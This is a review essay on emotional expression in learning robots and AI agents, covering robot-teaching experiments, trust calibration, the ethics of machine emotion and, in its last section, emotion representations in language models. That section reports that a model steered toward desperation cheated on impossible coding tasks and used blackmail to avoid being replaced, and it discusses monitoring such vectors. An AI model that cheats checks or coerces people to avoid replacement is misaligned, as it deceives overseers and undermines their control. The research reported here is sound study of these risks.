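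People typically began giving feedback halfway through the pointing in the mechanical sessions, but while the robot was still looking at the ball in the human-like sessions. In questionnaires, they rated the human-like robot as more able to feel pleasure (p = .002) and joy (p = .0001), and as more human-like, alive and likeable. Matarese and Sciutti conclude that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher.

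The results do not show that people could tell what the robot had learned from its emotional expressions. Neither measure tests this. People gave feedback earlier because the robot's gaze, not an emotional expression, showed them which ball it would choose. They also thought a smiling robot more capable of joy, which shows that they noticed the smile. People gave negative feedback while the robot hesitated, mostly before wrong choices but slightly even before correct ones. This should worry anyone who builds such robots, because the robot learns from the feedback and showing doubt can lead people to punish a correct choice.

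The 2021 journal version, Matarese, Sciutti and Rea's *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, reports that teachers understood the learning process better when the robot was expressive. Its movements, including its gaze, revealed its state more effectively than its facial expressions, which were the part closest to Broekens's proposal, though the hesitant movements sometimes led people to misread what the robot was doing.

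A group at the University of Naples continued this work. In *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction*, 28 people rated a set of expressive gestures online. Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues used these gestures in *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, in which another 28 people taught a robot that had to guess a code of two coloured balls. The robot responded to everyone's feedback with joy or sadness, and for half the participants it also showed hope or fear while pointing. About three quarters of those who also saw hope or fear thought the robot had learned from them, compared with half of the others, but the difference was not significant (p = .18).

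Hope and fear also had different meanings here than in Broekens's theory. They stood for how certain the robot was, so it settled into its strongest hope as its errors shrank to zero. A robot that followed Broekens's theory would show no hope by that point, so an owner who had learned to read one of these robots would misread the other.

The group then compared facial expressions with speech in *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, by Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues. The 108 participants watched over a video link as a robot learned to move two cubes between three pillars, and pressed a button when they thought it had mastered the task. The temporal difference error controlled the robot's spoken remarks, its facial expressions or a mixture, depending on which group the participant was in. People who heard remarks pressed the button sooner than those who saw expressions (p = .046), and the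 researchers conclude that speech is more transparent. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how close their button presses were to the moment the robot had actually learned the task, which is a better measure of understanding. The remarks could also be misleading, because a fully trained robot produces an error of zero, and at zero this robot could say that it was learning "in baby steps".

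Broekens's own test had the clearest design. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens asked 61 adults to teach a Nao robot the words for three colours. The participant named a colour, the robot lit its eyes, and the participant said whether it was right. The first group's robot showed no emotions. The second group's robot expressed joy, distress, hope and fear in words and poses whenever an actual or imagined error exceeded 0.2 in either direction. The third group's robot did the same and also named the colour it hoped for or feared, which partly meets the objection that an error has no content.

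The emotional expression made almost no difference. The robots learned equally fast, and people taught them in the same way. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant result was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the plain one (3.69 against 3.24 on a five-point scale, p = .034).

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that such expressions neither help nor hurt in simple tasks. With about 20 people in each group, it would be safer to conclude that the expressions had no large effect. Their explanation, that the task was to blame, is convincing. Anyone could follow the robot's progress without looking at its poses. The teacher chose every colour, so there was never a moment to step in. If the robot feared being asked for green, it was also unclear how the teacher should respond, since avoiding green would mean not teaching it. They recommend tasks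 that are too complex to take in at a glance, in which the robot acts partly on its own and the teacher can see from its emotional expressions how to help.

I think the experiment barely measured understanding. The user experience questionnaire had scales for perspicuity (how easy something is to understand) and dependability (which includes how predictable it seems), but the researchers dropped both because people's answers were too inconsistent.

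### Bringing appraisal back

Researchers still want to explain learning agents through affect, the positive or negative side of experience. *Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes an artificial affect signal for this purpose. But Broekens's recent models no longer rely on the temporal difference error alone. In 2024, he, Jussi Jokinen and others published a model that combines reinforcement learning with appraisal. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes such a model as formally linking reward processing, goal-directed learning, appraisal and emotional experience.

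Broekens co-wrote *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) with a group that included the psychologist Agnes Moors, whose theory they put into code. They argue that models built on learning signals often label numerical errors as affective states without psychological grounding, a criticism that seems to apply to the 2018 theory as well.

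In their model, affect depends on how far the agent is from its goal and how likely its best available action is to achieve it. In one task, the agent wants to throw a six. Before it has a die, it is 5 short of its goal and its affect is −5. Getting a die gives it a one in six chance, which raises its affect slightly to −4.83. A six brings its affect to +1. In one version of the task, any other number returns it to −5, while in another a five counts as a near miss and gives −1. In a second task, the agent walks down a corridor where each step carries a 10% risk of falling into a trap. If it knows the risk, its affect rises as it nears the end, because its chance of success increases from 0.81 with two steps to go to 0.9 with one. If it falls, its affect drops sharply.

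The exact numbers depend on simplifications that Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge, such as adding the two sources together. But their model differs fundamentally from the earlier TDRL theory, in which an agent that has got used to being far from its goal feels nothing. In their model, the agent keeps feeling bad until it reaches the goal or gives it up, and prediction errors only update its expectations.

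This may suit explanation better because the theory allows for many goals at once, each contributing to the agent's affect. An agent could in principle report which unmet goal contributes most and whether it has found a promising way to act. That would restore some of the information a BDI agent gets from its goal tree. So far the simulated agents have had only one goal each, and Hilpert and colleagues leave the comparison with human feelings to future experiments.

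## Emotional explanations and justified trust, 2020 to 2026

In 2017, Kaptein proposed, as a next step, testing whether a robot's explanations affect people's trust in it. Trust is justified when people rely on a system about as much as its reliability warrants, so a good explanation should sometimes make them rely on it less. People often rely on robots too much. According to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, nearly three in five participants in a virtual reality study followed a robot into danger, even after it had lost its way and admitted mistakes.

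An explanation can also convince people without being true. In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) point out that the causes an explainer proposes need not be the right ones, or even ones the explainer believes in. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual causes of the behaviour.

When a designer writes emotion words into a template, the words follow the script regardless of how well the agent is doing. They may raise trust, but they don't help people judge when to trust the agent. An emotion computed from the agent's internal state can help, because it varies with that state, but it is only as accurate as the agent's own estimates. In CAAF, if an agent wants an exit to be open with strength 1 and is 0.9 certain that it is open, its hope is 0.9 and its fear is 0.1, even if the exit is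 blocked. The display would accurately reflect the agent's state, but people who followed the agent would still end up at a blocked exit.

### Scripted emotion in a rescue team

Wang (2024) tested template wording in a master's thesis at TU Delft, *The impact of expressing emotion within explainable AI in human-agent teamwork*. Broekens was not involved, though his co-author Neerincx sat on the committee. Wang recruited 62 people, mostly through friends and student networks. Each spent five minutes in a computer game, searching 14 rooms with a robot for eight victims. A critically injured victim was worth six points and a mildly injured one three.

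The robot told the player what it was doing, often with a reason, and asked for decisions, such as whether to rescue a victim it had found. For one group, every message ended with an emotion and came with a matching robot face. For example, the robot followed "Moving to area 3 because it is the closest unexplored area" with "I am excited!" The other group got the same message without the last sentence.

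Wang chose the emotions with the help of a focus group. In an earlier draft, the robot was "sad" about having to search the rooms again, and in the final version it was "scared". This edit required no change to the agent, so the word did not describe the agent's state.

After the game, participants answered eight questions about trust and rated the robot on three scales from the Godspeed questionnaire, which robotics researchers often use to measure impressions of robots. The game recorded the other measures. Team performance was the percentage of possible points, adjusted upwards for teams that finished early.

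| Average | With emotion | Without emotion | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.27 | 3.52 | < .01 |
| Animacy (how alive it seems) | 3.72 | 2.93 | < .01 |
| Human-likeness | 3.44 | 2.63 | < .01 |
| Trust | 3.93 | 3.65 | .15 |
| Team performance | 70.7 | 57.3 | .086 |
| Messages sent to the robot | 15.1 | 12.1 | .019 |

Wang concludes that people tend to find emotional agents more trustworthy, but the difference in trust was not significant. Wang also used a regression to predict each person's trust from their impressions of animacy, likeability and human-likeness. With the other two held constant, an extra point of animacy was associated with 0.43 more trust and an extra point of likeability with 0.29 more, while an extra point of human-likeness was associated with 0.24 less (p = .03). Wang suggests that people may feel uneasy about machines that seem almost human, or may see the robot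 as a tool. Some participants found emotional expression from an emotionless agent counterproductive and even somewhat deceptive.

The negative result for human-likeness is fragile. On its own, human-likeness correlated positively with trust, at 0.5 or more. The relationship turns negative only in the regression, and the scales for human-likeness and animacy overlap so much that they share a question. If we apply the regression's coefficients to the differences between the groups, it still predicts slightly under 0.4 points more trust in the emotional robot overall.

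Wang also argues that emotion helped teams indirectly, by encouraging people to send more messages. Each extra message was associated with 4.2 more points of performance, so three extra messages would account for nearly all of the gap between the groups. But doing well may have led teams to send more messages, because the robot asked for a decision whenever it found a victim or an obstacle.

The experiment could not have shown that emotion makes trust more justified. The robot followed the same program in both groups, so any extra trust would have come from the emotional display alone. Testing whether trust is more justified would require a robot that is sometimes wrong and a record of whether people follow it when it is wrong. Wang had also planned to measure how understandable and predictable people found the robot, but dropped that scale after the pilot study.

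### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with a robot that made mistakes. George Mason University's news account, *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, reports that trust "declined faster and more dramatically" when the robot was expressive. The abstract of the paper, *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, instead reports that errors reliably reduced trust and influence, and that expressiveness amplified brain and hormone responses.

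Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes how fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with one of two versions of the Pepper robot, which a hidden person controlled from a script. The expressive version made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh". The other version followed the same script without moving. The robot made no errors in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons.

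In each round, participants chatted with the robot, chose a survival item for a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the researchers counted how often people changed their minds to agree with it. They also asked about trust, measured activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor, and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding.

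In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) report that a robot lost more than half its influence once it began making errors, and that reported trust fell sharply, whether or not the robot was expressive. Expressiveness changed how people's brains responded to the errors, with more activity in regions involved in reasoning about other minds. People with more oxytocin also trusted the expressive robot less and took its advice less often. The researchers think people treated the expressive robot's errors as a breach of social rules and became vigilant.

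This result is tentative because the full chain, from brain activity through oxytocin and trust to behaviour, appeared only with the expressive robot and came from exploratory analyses. In the main experiment, the errors always came in the last round of a long session, and further analyses that varied the order gave only small support. The robot's expressiveness consisted of gaze and gestures, and the researchers did not compute an emotion for it or test emotion words.

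The extra wariness may also not be a drawback. De Visser told George Mason University that trust must be "calibrated rather than simply maximized", and people should trust a robot less when it starts giving illogical advice. If they lose trust in an expressive robot sooner, its expressiveness may have made their trust more justified. Continuing to distrust the robot after it had recovered would be a drawback, but the experiment couldn't test for this because no round followed the errors.

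### Whether machine emotion deceives people

Some robot ethicists have a different objection to emotional machines, that they mislead people about what a machine is. van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, cite a principle from Boden and other ethicists that designers should not make robots deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". A robot that says it is scared suggests that something is at stake for it. Children may be especially likely to believe this, and Broekens and Kaptein did their long study of emotion words with children.

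Emotional expression can convey true information about a machine's internal state, as when a robot's smile reflects its learning signal. But a display that accurately reflects a positive prediction error can still persuade people that the robot is enjoying itself. The people who taught the expressive iCub rated it as more capable of joy.

Another reply is that telling people the truth makes little difference. Three early studies with children suggested this. In one, children still felt companionship with a robot after researchers had explained its technology and let them control it. In another, they ascribed feelings and free will to a robot they had seen somebody program. In the third, introducing the robot as a machine or as a friend made no difference to how children judged its mental abilities.

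van Straten and colleagues suspected that these studies had told children the wrong things. Children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind, so learning about its machinery need not change what they think about its feelings. In their own experiment, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes playing with a Nao robot. An experimenter interrupted 14 times, either to point out human capacities the robot lacked, or to add something unrelated, such as a fact about fairytale characters. The robot said the same things to everyone.

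Children who were told what the robot lacked thought it less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves. They also felt less as if they were with another person and had less trust that the robot was honest and well-meaning, but they felt just as close to it. So the second reply fails, at least for children of this age, if the information is about the robot's mind. Because the robot behaved the same way with both groups, some of the other children's trust probably rested on a mistaken idea of what it was. Encouragingly, the result for closeness suggests that telling children a robot is a machine need not reduce their affection for it.

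In the Leiden University podcast episode *Robots & Emotions, are we moving from AI to EI?*, Broekens, who regards machine emotions as simulations, discussed whether robots can have emotions. The episode also covered the European Union's AI Act, which bans emotion recognition in education and the workplace. The ban concerns systems that read people's emotions, not machines that express their own, so it would not apply to a classroom robot that smiled when its own learning went well. But Broekens and Chetouani also suggested that a robot could interpret its teacher's anger as feedback, and the ban might well apply to that in a school or an office.

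### Deeper explanations and acceptance

If emotions can mislead, it matters how much people need to know about an agent's inner workings. Dazeley and colleagues argue that, besides the data behind a single decision, people need to know an agent's beliefs and motivations, what it thinks others intend, how it interprets cultural expectations and how it produced the explanation itself. They call an approach that combines these Broad-XAI, and say people need this depth to accept and trust an AI's decisions. They also expect it to help people judge when to override a machine, which is closer to justified trust.

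Their main example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. They suggest that such a car might explain that it believed the person was giving way, or that it wanted to stay in its lane for an approaching exit. They do not claim that either was the actual cause. According to preliminary findings they cite, the system detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard. It did not do so because emergency braking had been left off to avoid erratic driving.

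An explanation by beliefs and motivations would have sounded natural but left out this crucial fact about how people had set up the car. Dazeley and colleagues allow for faults and wrong settings, and they want explanations to be verifiable. Still, the case shows that an explanation can be deep without being faithful. The paper proposes Broad-XAI but does not test whether people given such explanations trust machines more wisely. It supports emotion words only where they express an agent's actual beliefs and motivations, as CAAF's emotions would.

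### Emotion inside language models

Language models often use emotion words, though nobody wrote templates for these words or connected them to a learning signal. The models learn to predict text written by people, and developers then train them to act as an assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated what produces the emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the most capable models.

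The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern characteristic of that emotion. They can measure how active a vector is, or add it to the model's activity, which they call steering.

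Steering changed the model's behaviour. On programming tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the desperation vector and about 70% when they strengthened it. In a test where an early version of the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, it did so in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when steered towards desperation and none when steered towards calm. The researchers stress that these results do not show that the model feels anything.

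Other models have similar representations. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that these representations are consistent across languages. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering them had measurable effects in all nine models tested. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, found that such steering also shapes how agents act over many steps.

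A model's expressed emotion tracks these representations only loosely. They sometimes agree, as when the vector for surprise rose sharply as Claude noticed that the user hadn't attached a contract they claimed to have attached. But when Sofroniew and colleagues added desperation on one impossible programming task, the model cheated every time, and its reasoning in the transcript they print shows no emotion. When they suppressed calm instead, it also cheated every time, but with outbursts in capital letters, so a reader judging by tone would have wrongly trusted the model with added desperation.

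Asking the model how it feels does not solve the problem. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight smaller models rate their happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during conversations, and compared the ratings with measurements of internal activity. Even where the ratings and measurements were positively and significantly related, the state before the question explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, and the state after it explained 13.6%. The question itself changed the state, but so did a question about the length of the last answer, by just as much. Steering usually moved the ratings in the expected direction, so they were not arbitrary. But a rating matched its intended state better than the other three states in only 9 of 32 cases, and larger models did no better.

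*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states such as pain, sadness and fear into two models. In at least 99.7% of trials, a model gave the same report with the state present as it gave from the text alone. The models seem to have judged their state from the text, much as an outsider would.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, which summarises work by Sofroniew and colleagues, advises against taking a model's emotional expressions at face value. It also argues against training models to hide these expressions, because the underlying representations might remain and the model might learn to conceal them. It suggests monitoring the emotion vectors directly, so that a surge in the desperation vector could warn of bad behaviour.

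This resembles Broekens's approach to learning robots, but an emotion vector is harder to interpret than a robot's prediction error because it follows whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, including other people's. In the blackmail test, an observer could not tell from the desperation vector alone whose desperation it was, because it rose when the model read an executive's plea to keep an affair secret and again when the model considered its own situation.
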